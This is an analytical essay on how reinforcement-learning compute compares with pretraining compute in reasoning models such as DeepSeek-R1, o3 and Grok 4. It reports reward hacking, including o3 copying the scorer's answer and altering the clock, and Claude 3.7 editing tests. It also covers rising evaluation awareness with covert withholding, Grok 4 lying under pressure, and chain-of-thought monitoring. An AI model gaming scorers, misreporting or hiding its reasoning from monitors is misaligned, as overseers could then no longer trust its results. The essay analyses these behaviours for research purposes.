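Some of the human style of R1's reasoning came from these examples. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues caution that the vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They also think R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have the potential to go beyond the limits of human habits. If so, developers would have a reason to stop requiring readable reasoning. The same trade-off between readability and capability is relevant to the unusual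 reasoning text of OpenAI's o3.

R1-Zero's RL may have used as little as around 0.2 per cent of the FLOP used in pretraining, a share similar to InstructGPT's. But R1-Zero drifted differently because its reference model changed during training and its reward ignored how it reasoned, whereas InstructGPT had a fixed reference model and a reward that depended on the whole answer. These differences explain R1-Zero's language mixing better than the compute ratio does.

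### A rising reward and a falling score

R1's final RL stage also included general requests such as creative writing, which no simple program can check. DeepSeek used two learned reward models for these, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3, rather than human raters, had compared. V3 judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

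DeepSeek still observed what it calls reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps, the policy's helpfulness reward kept rising while its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, which is a form of early stopping, like the limits on KL divergence in RLHF. The policy generated about 205,000 answers in those 400 steps, fewer than InstructGPT generated during its RL.

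The Codeforces result does not quite establish reward overfitting. The helpfulness model does not measure programming, so the decline could instead be a lost skill, like those InstructGPT lost during RL. A second, independent measure of helpfulness would distinguish the two explanations.

The reward hacking that DeepSeek documents came from the learned reward model, not the rule-based checks. Those checks had flaws too. The 22,000 science questions were multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the reward between one eighth and one quarter of the time. But a model that could work out the answer would earn it more often, so RL still favoured reasoning. As in the earlier worked example, an exploit takes over only when it earns more reward than doing the task properly.

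### V3.2: over 10 per cent

DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training in 2024, or 0.2 per cent of the pretraining hours. A year later, it reported that V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. It also describes this share as the RL budget. If the 10 per cent is relative to V3's 2,664,000 pretraining hours, V3.2's post-training used at least 266,000 hours, almost twice as many as the whole R1 project. That threshold would be slightly higher if DeepSeek also counted V3.2's 944 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Because DeepSeek reported a share of cost, the ratio in FLOP may well be lower, as it was for R1-Zero.

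DeepSeek says it saw consistent gains as it extended RL and expects more from a larger budget. But longer training also made several sources of instability more important, and V3.2's training differed from R1's in four ways to deal with them:

- The model writes a large batch of answers and learns from it in several updates, so by the last one the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. DeepSeek now ignores failed answers when the two policies have moved too far apart.
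- In a mixture of experts, the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can send the same token through different experts. An update then changes parameters that did not produce the answer. DeepSeek records the route during writing and reuses it in training, which it found crucial.
- Excluding very unlikely tokens during writing improves the text, but if training does not apply the same exclusion, the probabilities no longer match. DeepSeek now applies it in both places.
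- The old method of estimating KL divergence gave huge weight to tokens that the current policy considered far less likely than the reference did. The resulting errors built up and degraded the model's writing. DeepSeek corrected the formula.

None of these problems requires a flawed reward, so a model's text can deteriorate in a long RL run because the updates are inaccurate, even if the model has not learned to exploit anything. Someone who sees only the strange text would find it hard to tell whether inaccurate updates or reward exploitation caused it.

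DeepSeek further weakened the link to the starting policy, finding that some subjects, including mathematics, did better with a weak KL penalty or none. This is consistent with the idea that the penalty AlphaStar and VPT needed helps little when a model already solves many of its tasks.

For reasoning and tool-use tasks, V3.2's reward combines a rule-based check, a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. For general requests, a language model grades each answer against criteria written for that request. DeepSeek first used RL to train specialist models in six areas, such as mathematics and coding with tools, and used their outputs to train the final model. It then trained the final model on all task types in a single RL stage, because training in successive stages can make a model forget earlier skills.

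The length penalty may have lowered V3.2's performance. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced penalty and only on reasoning tasks. Its Codeforces rating was 2,701, against 2,386 for V3.2, but it used 77,000 tokens per problem instead of 42,000. The reasoning-only training data could account for some of the gain. Despite its stronger length penalty, V3.2 often checked its own work repeatedly when using tools, and sometimes exceeded its 128,000-token limit before finishing.

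The variety of tasks also mattered, as it did in CoinRun. DeepSeek created 1,827 artificial environments, such as a travel-planning system with its own database, each with tools and an automatic check. RL on these tasks improved V3.2's scores on three tests with unfamiliar tools. An earlier model whose RL covered only coding and search did not improve on those tests. The result concerns how widely skills transfer and does not show whether more varied tasks also reduce exploits.

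### Newer open-weight models

For newer models with public parameters, pretraining compute is easier to estimate than RL compute. One exception is MiniMax-M1, a 2025 model with 46 billion active parameters from the Chinese company MiniMax. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists three weeks of RL on 512 H800 chips, or 258,000 chip-hours, at a cost of about $530,000. It also lists 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At DeepSeek's efficiency, that pretraining would take 1.7 million chip-hours, which puts RL at 15 per cent of continued pretraining. The ratio to all pretraining should be lower, because MiniMax had already pretrained the model that M1 was built on.

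DeepSeek pretrained its 2026 model V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times V3's pretraining compute. RL at 10 per cent of that would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, at least fifteen times as much as R1-Zero used. An anonymous online comparison, *DeepSeek V4*, lists V4's post-training compute as unspecified and calls it comparable to V3.2's, but gives no evidence.

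The Chinese company Xiaomi pretrained MiMo-V2-Flash and the later MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens each. This comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 15 billion active parameters, and about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 42 billion according to Xiaomi.

Both companies have also adopted a training method that makes the ratio harder to define. DeepSeek trains V4's specialist models with fine-tuning and RL, then merges their skills into one model through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist would give to each token. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method as a way to scale up post-training compute efficiently. The final model may pick up habits that the specialists learned through RL, even if it has had little or no RL itself.

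## OpenAI's o1 and o3: ten times more reinforcement learning

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek-R1, and released o3 in April 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes the series as trained with large-scale RL on chains of thought. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes or the number of tokens they generated in training, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio of RL to pretraining compute as they can for R1. But it has disclosed that training compute increased tenfold from o1 to o3, and several groups have studied o3's behaviour closely.

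### What the launch chart measures

The chart in OpenAI's launch presentation plotted scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute. The final o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI thinks the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25 per cent.

If the axis instead included pretraining, and o3's total was 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, the early o1 would have had 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about one eightieth of GPT-3's pretraining and far too little for competition mathematics. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 versions whose pretraining had barely begun.

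OpenAI's statements support Epoch AI's reading. In its launch post, under a heading about scaling RL, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". According to The Decoder, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese also credited the larger scale of RL for o3's lead over o1.

Ten times the compute need not mean ten times as many rollouts. RL compute grows with the number of tokens generated, and o3 thinks for longer than o1 and calls tools. If o3's rollouts were ten times as long, OpenAI could have used ten times the compute for the same number of rollouts and updates. This matters because the number of rollouts determines how likely a rare exploit is to turn up, and the number of updates limits how far training can reinforce it.

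### How large the ratio could have been

Epoch AI based its guess at o1's RL compute on DeepSeek-R1, which had similar benchmark scores. It had estimated that R1's RL training took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but DeepSeek's later disclosures showed that this was at least ten times too high. Epoch AI had also argued that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, because it believed two models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL. Only Llama-Nemotron Ultra still supports that argument.

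The estimate of o3's RL compute depends heavily on the figure assumed for o1. Each row of the table uses another model's RL compute as a stand-in for o1's and multiplies it by ten for o3. OpenAI has not disclosed the pretraining compute of o3's base model, so the last column uses Llama 3.1 405B's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Assumed RL compute for o1 | o1 | o3 | o3's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, 4,000 tokens per answer | 6 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²² | 0.15% |
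| R1-Zero, longest possible answers | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²³ | 1.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI's original estimate for R1 | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 15% |

Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably a larger model than R1, since it costs much more to run, and that would raise the figures in every row. OpenAI might also have trained more efficiently than DeepSeek because it had worked on reasoning models for longer, or less efficiently because it had more chips available.

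Spending gives another rough check. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that spending on RL was "small for all players" and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He thought o1 and R1 were at a similar scale. R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours cost about $200,000 at $2 an hour, which is within his range. His figures may have been only illustrations, and he could only infer other companies' budgets.

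Amodei also put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. If o3's RL cost ten times as much as R1-Zero's, it cost about $2 million, or 7 per cent of a $30 million pretraining run. If o1's RL cost $1 million, o3's would have cost $10 million, a third of that run. A ratio in dollars can therefore look much higher than one in FLOP, as it did for R1.

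If o1 and o3 had the same base model, the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute also rose tenfold. Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o. If so, comparing o1 with o3 is an unusually good way to judge the effect of more RL, although OpenAI also changed the tasks and gave o3 tools.

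Outside estimates for other companies in the same period were low. Kourabi and Patel think Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch was less than 5 per cent of its pretraining compute, and they put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at about 5 per cent. Two months after o3's release, Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining.

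### Plans for RL to dominate

OpenAI's researchers intended RL's share of compute to grow. Dan Roberts, a physicist who joined the company in 2024, gave a talk in May 2025 that a Chinese translation records as *九年內實現AGI?* (2025). He showed a picture of the compute behind each model, in which GPT-4o used only pretraining, o1 added some RL, and o3 had perhaps a little more. He said that later there would be a lot of RL, and that it would eventually overwhelm pretraining. Roberts called the picture schematic but right in its direction, so it doesn't give a ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

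Roberts then borrowed a slide by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that compares intelligence to a cake with RL as the cherry on top. He wanted to keep the cake the same size and crush it with a giant cherry. He described this view as contrarian but said OpenAI was serious about it.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, also thought reasoning had plenty of room to grow, citing an "overhang" of compute, data and algorithmic improvements (Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*). In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, said that developers were spending more compute on RL than on pretraining. He based this on "what people say on Twitter" (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), so the remark is evidence of little more than what people in the field believed.

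Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to be brief. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it would grow only as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year. OpenAI's charts showed scores rising steadily with each tenfold increase in RL compute, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) later fitted results with a curve that levels off.

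Epoch AI also warned that suitable problems might run out. If a developer uses the extra compute for more attempts at the same problems, the model may overfit to them, as the CoinRun agents did when trained on a small set of levels.

### What o3 did to the scorer

OpenAI used RL to train o3 to use tools, including web search and a Python interpreter. A model that can run programs, unlike InstructGPT, can access files, timers and sometimes the scoring code.

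METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on RE-Bench and 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, June 2025). RE-Bench consists of a few open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster. HCAST is larger and more varied, and consists mostly of software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked the scorer in every run.

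In one case METR asked for a faster version of a program. The scorer calculated the correct answer for comparison before it ran o3's code. o3's program searched through the functions that were running, found the scorer's copy of the answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the work done on the graphics chip. In other runs o3 changed the clock so that slow code appeared fast.

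o3 hacked about forty times as often in RE-Bench as in HCAST. METR's main explanation is that o3 could usually see the scoring code in RE-Bench and usually could not in HCAST. The tasks differ in other ways too, so visibility may not explain the whole gap. The compute ratio cannot explain any of it, because the same model, with the same RL training, attempted both sets.

Telling o3 not to cheat did not reliably stop it. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its solution matched the user's intention, it answered no, which makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. Because o3 could describe the intention and still wrote code that ignored it, its behavior only partly resembles that of the CoastRunners boat, whose network had no representation of what its designers wanted.

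Pretraining on human text may even have made these exploits easier to find. An agent that starts from random actions has to find a loophole by chance. Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block over. A language model has read a great deal of code, and it can inspect a scorer, find a weakness and write a program to exploit it in a single attempt. The earlier calculation of how rarely an exploit appears treated attempts as random draws from the base model's habits, so it understates the risk once a model can reason about how it is being scored.

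METR tested only the finished model, so its results do not establish what OpenAI's RL had rewarded. The obvious explanation for them is training on coding tasks with flawed tests. Patel and Kourabi point out that heavy use of unit tests teaches a model to pass the tests, which is not quite the same as writing good code. But o3 might also have inferred from its instructions that only the score mattered. A direct test would compare versions of o3 from different points in its RL on the same tasks, but METR did not have them.

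Anthropic's experience suggests that better rewards reduce hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, sometimes edited test files to make its code pass. Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic reduced this behaviour significantly in Claude 4 by improving its training environments, clarifying the reward signals and monitoring for hacks. Anthropic has not disclosed how much RL either model received. If Claude 4 received more, as the industry trend suggests, hacking fell while RL increased.

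OpenAI found a milder problem in its own tests. When it let o3 browse the web during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the model sometimes found the exact answers online. OpenAI blocked the websites where it had seen this happen, had a second model check every attempt for suspicious behaviour, and counted the flagged attempts as wrong. A person with a browser might have found the same pages, so this is weaker evidence about RL than a rewritten clock.

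### A private vocabulary

o3 uses some words in ways that few people would in the reasoning it writes before its answer. Ordinary users cannot see this raw chain of thought, but Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had access to it while working with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They found that o3 used "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" far more often than is normal in English, and often where the dictionary meaning made little sense. The model also wrote about "watchers", apparently meaning whoever might be checking its work.

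A habit like this can be a large departure from the base model even though it affects few words. Suppose a word makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the base model's reasoning and RL raises it to one in 1,000. The KL divergence is then

0.001 × ln(100) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.99999) ≈ 0.0036 nats per token.

Over a chain of 10,000 tokens this adds up to about 36 nats, more than three times the divergence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed GPT-2 for a whole passage. A KL penalty over the full chain of thought would therefore strongly discourage the habit unless it increased reward. OpenAI has not said whether it used such a penalty for o3.

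The habit could have spread by accident, as R1-Zero's mixed languages may have done. It could also be useful shorthand. If "vantage" came to stand for a longer idea, the model would save tokens by using it, and a reader would need to learn its new meaning.

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) looked for similar effects in 14 reasoning models, using another language model to grade how readable their reasoning was. Most models trained by RL on outcomes, with the exception of Claude models, wrote reasoning that was partly unreadable, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Reasoning was less readable on harder questions.

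Two of his tests seem to conflict. When he made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the strange passages apparently helped. But when he sampled many chains of thought for the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to reach the right answer. Both results make sense if the model relies on whatever it has already written. Deleting half of a calculation would lower accuracy in any language, and a plain version of the same calculation might have worked just as well. In that case developers could require readable reasoning with little loss of performance, which agrees with DeepSeek's small-model experiment on rewarding consistent language.

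Length of RL is a weak explanation for the differences between models. Claude's reasoning stayed readable even though Anthropic also trained its models with RL, while R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read after an RL run that may have used as little as 0.2 per cent of its pretraining FLOP. How a developer treats the reasoning probably matters more. Fine-tuning on clear examples before RL gives the model a readable style to start from, and a reward for readability or a KL penalty helps preserve it. Without any of these, more RL gives accidental habits more time to spread. Comparing companies cannot settle the question, because none has published both how much RL its models received and everything it did to their reasoning.

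### Evaluation awareness in one training run

Schoen and colleagues also had access to versions of a model from different points in a single RL run, which is rarer. OpenAI had aimed this run at capabilities and had not yet applied its safety training. The researchers counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and found that the rate rose from 2 per cent early in the run to 20.6 per cent late in the run.

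The odds of the model mentioning a test rose about thirteenfold between the two versions, although probably nobody set out to reward such remarks. Both versions had the same pretraining and came from the same company, so differences in pretraining or between companies cannot explain the change. The result is some of the best evidence that continued RL changes more than a model's skill at its tasks.

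RL could have produced them indirectly in several ways. RL tasks are tests with a scorer, and a model that works out how the scorer operates may earn more reward. Such a model would naturally carry the habit into other situations. The model might also have become better at noticing artificial details in the researchers' scenarios as it became more capable. Or it might have had the same suspicions from the start and begun to write them down as its reasoning grew longer. The measurement covers only what appears in the text, and it comes from one run, with no comparison run on different tasks.

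Whichever explanation is right, a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a good result harder for evaluators to interpret. Schoen and colleagues found evidence of this when they altered the model's reasoning to remove or add such suspicions. Models took covert actions, such as withholding information from the user, less often when their reasoning described the situation as a test.

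### Whether more RL makes reasoning harder to monitor

Monitoring depends on whether a reader can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing, which is not the same as whether the prose looks normal. OpenAI measured this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues. They gave a language model the job of monitor and built 13 evaluations for it, of three types:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to recognise from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
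- In process tests, it has to identify which method the model used to reach its answer.
- In outcome-property tests, it has to detect a particular feature of the result, such as an exploited scorer.

The score multiplies the share of hacks that the monitor catches by the share of honest attempts that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the hacks and flags 10 per cent of the honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, since it leaves no honest attempt unflagged.

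Guan and colleagues isolated the effect of RL by scoring versions of OpenAI's models from different stages of RL training. Monitorability did not fall materially as training went on, even at the scale of the company's largest runs at the time. They also found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. RL tends to lengthen reasoning, as it did for R1-Zero, and the extra length could offset some loss of clarity in the wording.

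The study also varied the amount of pretraining. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A heavily pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Reducing the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute by pretraining a bigger model might therefore make its written reasoning less informative, even if its vocabulary stayed closer to human English.

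OpenAI tested its own models with its own evaluations. It later released much of the material, including datasets and reference code, so that other developers could repeat the measurements. It also added results to the system cards of o3 and several later models. Some evaluations rely on private data and remain closed.

The finding is compatible with o3's strange vocabulary. A monitor can catch a plan to change the clock if the plan appears in the text, even when "overshadow" appears in the next sentence. The finding also limits what the rise in evaluation awareness shows, because the researchers could count the model's remarks about being tested only when it wrote them down. If later training taught a model to leave such suspicions out of its written reasoning, the measured rate would fall, and the monitorability tests would be one of the few ways to notice.

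## Grok 4: as much reinforcement learning as pretraining

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, three months after OpenAI released o3. OpenAI had left outsiders to guess how its RL compared with pretraining. xAI indicated that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, a ratio of one. The estimates for o3 worked out above run from 0.15 to 15 per cent.

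### What xAI said and what it drew

xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI also claimed a sixfold gain in training compute efficiency and many more problems with checkable answers, which had previously been mostly in mathematics and coding. The run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". The post doesn't make clear whose previous training this refers to, and it gives no FLOP count or ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

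The speakers at the livestreamed launch used "ten times" in different ways. Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, according to Buntz's *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (2025). Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, used it to compare Grok 4's RL compute with that of rival models, according to both Buntz and a rough machine transcript, Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, in The Information, gave another version, in which Grok 4 had ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Ba's version must have been a guess, since rivals had not published their RL compute.

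The claim of parity comes mainly from a chart in the launch video. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Toby Ord, University of Oxford, November 2025) reproduces the chart, which shows pretraining and RL compute for successive Grok models. The two areas are about equal for Grok 4, but Ord writes only that the chart suggests xAI had reached parity.

The chart and the spoken claims cannot all describe total training compute. Suppose Grok 3 and Grok 4 used the same amount of compute for pretraining, Grok 4 used as much for RL as for pretraining, and Grok 3 used a tenth as much for RL as Grok 4 did. If pretraining is 1 unit, Grok 3 used 1.1 units in total and Grok 4 used 2. Total compute therefore less than doubled, so Musk's second tenfold increase makes sense only for RL compute.

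Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and elsewhere that it took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. It started from details of Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up since, relying largely on company statements that it calls "often vague". The estimate therefore cannot confirm those statements, but it gives a sense of scale. If reinforcement learning took half of the hours, it would have occupied all of Colossus for about 26 days, which xAI could have managed. Half of the money is $245 million, compared with the $1 million in Amodei's example of six months earlier.

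If the FLOP were split evenly, RL would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁶, some 4,000 times the upper limit for R1-Zero. But the bars may stand for chip time, which RL tends to use less efficiently, as it did for R1-Zero. xAI charged five times as much for a token that Grok 4 wrote as for one that it read, a crude sign of how much more chip time writing takes. If RL performed a fifth as many FLOP per hour of chip time as pretraining, equal chip time would mean a FLOP ratio of 0.2, or about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, still more than a thousand times R1-Zero's upper limit.

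### The bill after parity

Let ρ be the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. Training the model costs 1 + ρ times as much as pretraining alone, and multiplying the RL by ten raises the total by a factor of

(1 + 10ρ) / (1 + ρ).

| Ratio before | Total before | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
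| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first row is Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3, in which a tenfold increase in RL adds less than a tenth to the cost of training. The third row starts with equal spending on RL and pretraining, so the same increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. Assuming an even split, a tenfold increase in RL would raise that to about $2.7 billion. Each further tenfold increase would multiply the total by almost ten.

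Whether the chart shows FLOP or chip time matters less for cost, because developers pay for chip time. If it shows chip time, the costs in the table are correct, even though the FLOP ratio would be lower.

### Ord's argument

A developer can improve a reasoning model with more RL or with more inference, which means letting the finished model write longer reasoning. Ord compares the returns using OpenAI's charts for o1 on AIME. About 100 times more inference raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while about 100 times more RL raised it from roughly 33 to 66 per cent. The score rose steadily with each tenfold increase in either, but about half as fast with RL. Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL takes four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times more RL.

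The 10,000 figure is rounded. If a gain of 33 points over two tenfold steps continues in a straight line, a gain of 60 points takes a factor of about 4,300. The later chart that includes o3 rises from 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold steps, which gives a factor of about 7,400 for the same 60 points. Neither correction changes his conclusion much.

Ord also checked the rule using curves that plot scores against the number of tokens a model writes. The rule predicts that ten times more RL should be worth about three times more inference, the square root of ten. o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. On coding and science tests, GPT-5 likewise matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits a further tenfold increase in RL, but Ord inferred that increase from the pattern itself.

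He attributes the poor returns to how little RL learns from its compute. He estimates that it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, which is close to Byrnes's figure. A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit per rollout, or 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout, whereas predicting the next token of ordinary text typically supplies a bit or more. As the objections to Byrnes suggest, this need not limit how far RL can change a model's goals, but it is a plausible reason for slow gains in ability.

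The comparison with pretraining is less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two earlier estimates that such a step is worth about 1,000 times more inference, which by his own rule would require a millionfold increase in RL. He thinks RL had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. He calculates that xAI would have to replace each GPU in Colossus with five new data centres the size of Colossus and use five years of the world's electricity. The estimate multiplies three rough conversion rates, so the exact figure means little, but the true figure would have to be thousands of times smaller for such a step to be affordable.

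Ord expected that scaling RL up by another 10 or 100 times would bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that cheap RL scaling would then end. Further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model, whereas they can spread the cost of training over all users. In one comparison he cites, Anthropic's first reasoning model got most of its advantage over its predecessor by making good use of about 30 times more tokens.

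### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this, including that RL helps largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, and that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure and how long the cost of inference lasts, but not the arithmetic of scaling past parity.

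The figure depends on slopes read from a few points, on charts whose axis numbers OpenAI had removed. Ord can partly answer this objection, because one version of the o1 chart has relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. Epoch AI's point about algorithms is harder to answer. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as DeepSeek's method. Since the slope determines the number of tenfold steps, doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny share of training compute, so curves from o1 and o3 may understate what later developers achieved.

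Epoch AI also points out that a model can't do some tasks without more RL, however much inference it gets, and gives many of METR's long tasks as examples. Those tasks have no exchange rate between RL and inference. The rate also can't hold for models with almost no RL. Taken literally, it implies that a base model could match a version with 10,000 times more RL by writing 100 times as much, but Ord describes RL as what makes long reasoning useful.

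Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that cheaper models often learn by imitating larger ones, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability.

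### The record since

Events have supported parts of both arguments. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to post-training and RL on a single base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the decrease to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training. This is the phase Ord described, when scaling RL took relatively little compute.

Models kept improving in 2026. SWE-Marathon is a set of engineering tasks that can take several hours and millions of tokens. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, lists success rates on these tasks of 29 per cent for Grok 4.5, 26 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (xAI has been called SpaceXAI since Musk's SpaceX acquired it.) These token counts support Ord's view that new abilities bring large inference costs. But SpaceXAI claims that Grok 4.5 gets its results in half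 as many steps as other leading models, the kind of saving Epoch AI expected.

None of this tests Ord's forecast, because he allowed for another jump or two and because developers changed pretraining, data and RL together. Grok 4.5, for example, was pretrained on data up to January 2026 and trained further on records of programmers' work in the coding tool Cursor. At most, these results show that the 10,000-fold figure is too uncertain to use for planning. Whatever the slope, once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further greatly increases total training compute. A method with twice Ord's slope would need 100 times more RL for the same gain, which would still multiply the total by about fifty.

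### How Grok 4 behaved

Grok 4 provides very little evidence about drift, reward overfitting or narrow exploits, even though its claimed ratio makes it one of the most relevant cases. xAI released it without the usual safety documentation, as Nolan (2025) reported a week later in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August. The card lists three kinds of RL, with rewards from human feedback, verifiable answers and grading by another model. It does not give their shares, so we cannot tell how much of the RL used rewards like InstructGPT's and how much used rewards like R1-Zero's.

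The card has no test of reward hacking. The closest is MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. The evaluators collect the model's answer under pressure, then ask for its belief in a neutral setting. They count the answer as a lie if the model's belief is consistent and the answer clearly contradicts it. Grok 4 lied on 43 per cent of the questions. xAI reports that instructing the model to be honest reduces lying, and it includes such an instruction in the released model. METR's request that o3 not cheat worked less reliably, but the two tests measure different behaviour.

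xAI's own safety framework set a limit of 50 per cent on this measure, according to the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. A week after publishing the framework, the company announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Without the amount and kind of RL behind each model, the two scores cannot connect lying with the compute ratio.

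A calculation suggests why a test for exploits would have been valuable. If Grok 4 had ten times DeepSeek-V3's active parameters, or 370 billion, and wrote 20,000 tokens per rollout, each rollout would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The range of RL compute above would allow 1.4 to 4 billion rollouts. A behaviour that the base model showed once in a billion attempts would have a 75 to 98 per cent chance of appearing at least once, compared with 0.5 per cent for R1-Zero. The model's size and rollout length are guesses, and an exploit that appears once would spread only if the scorer were flawed, so this only roughly indicates Grok 4's exposure.

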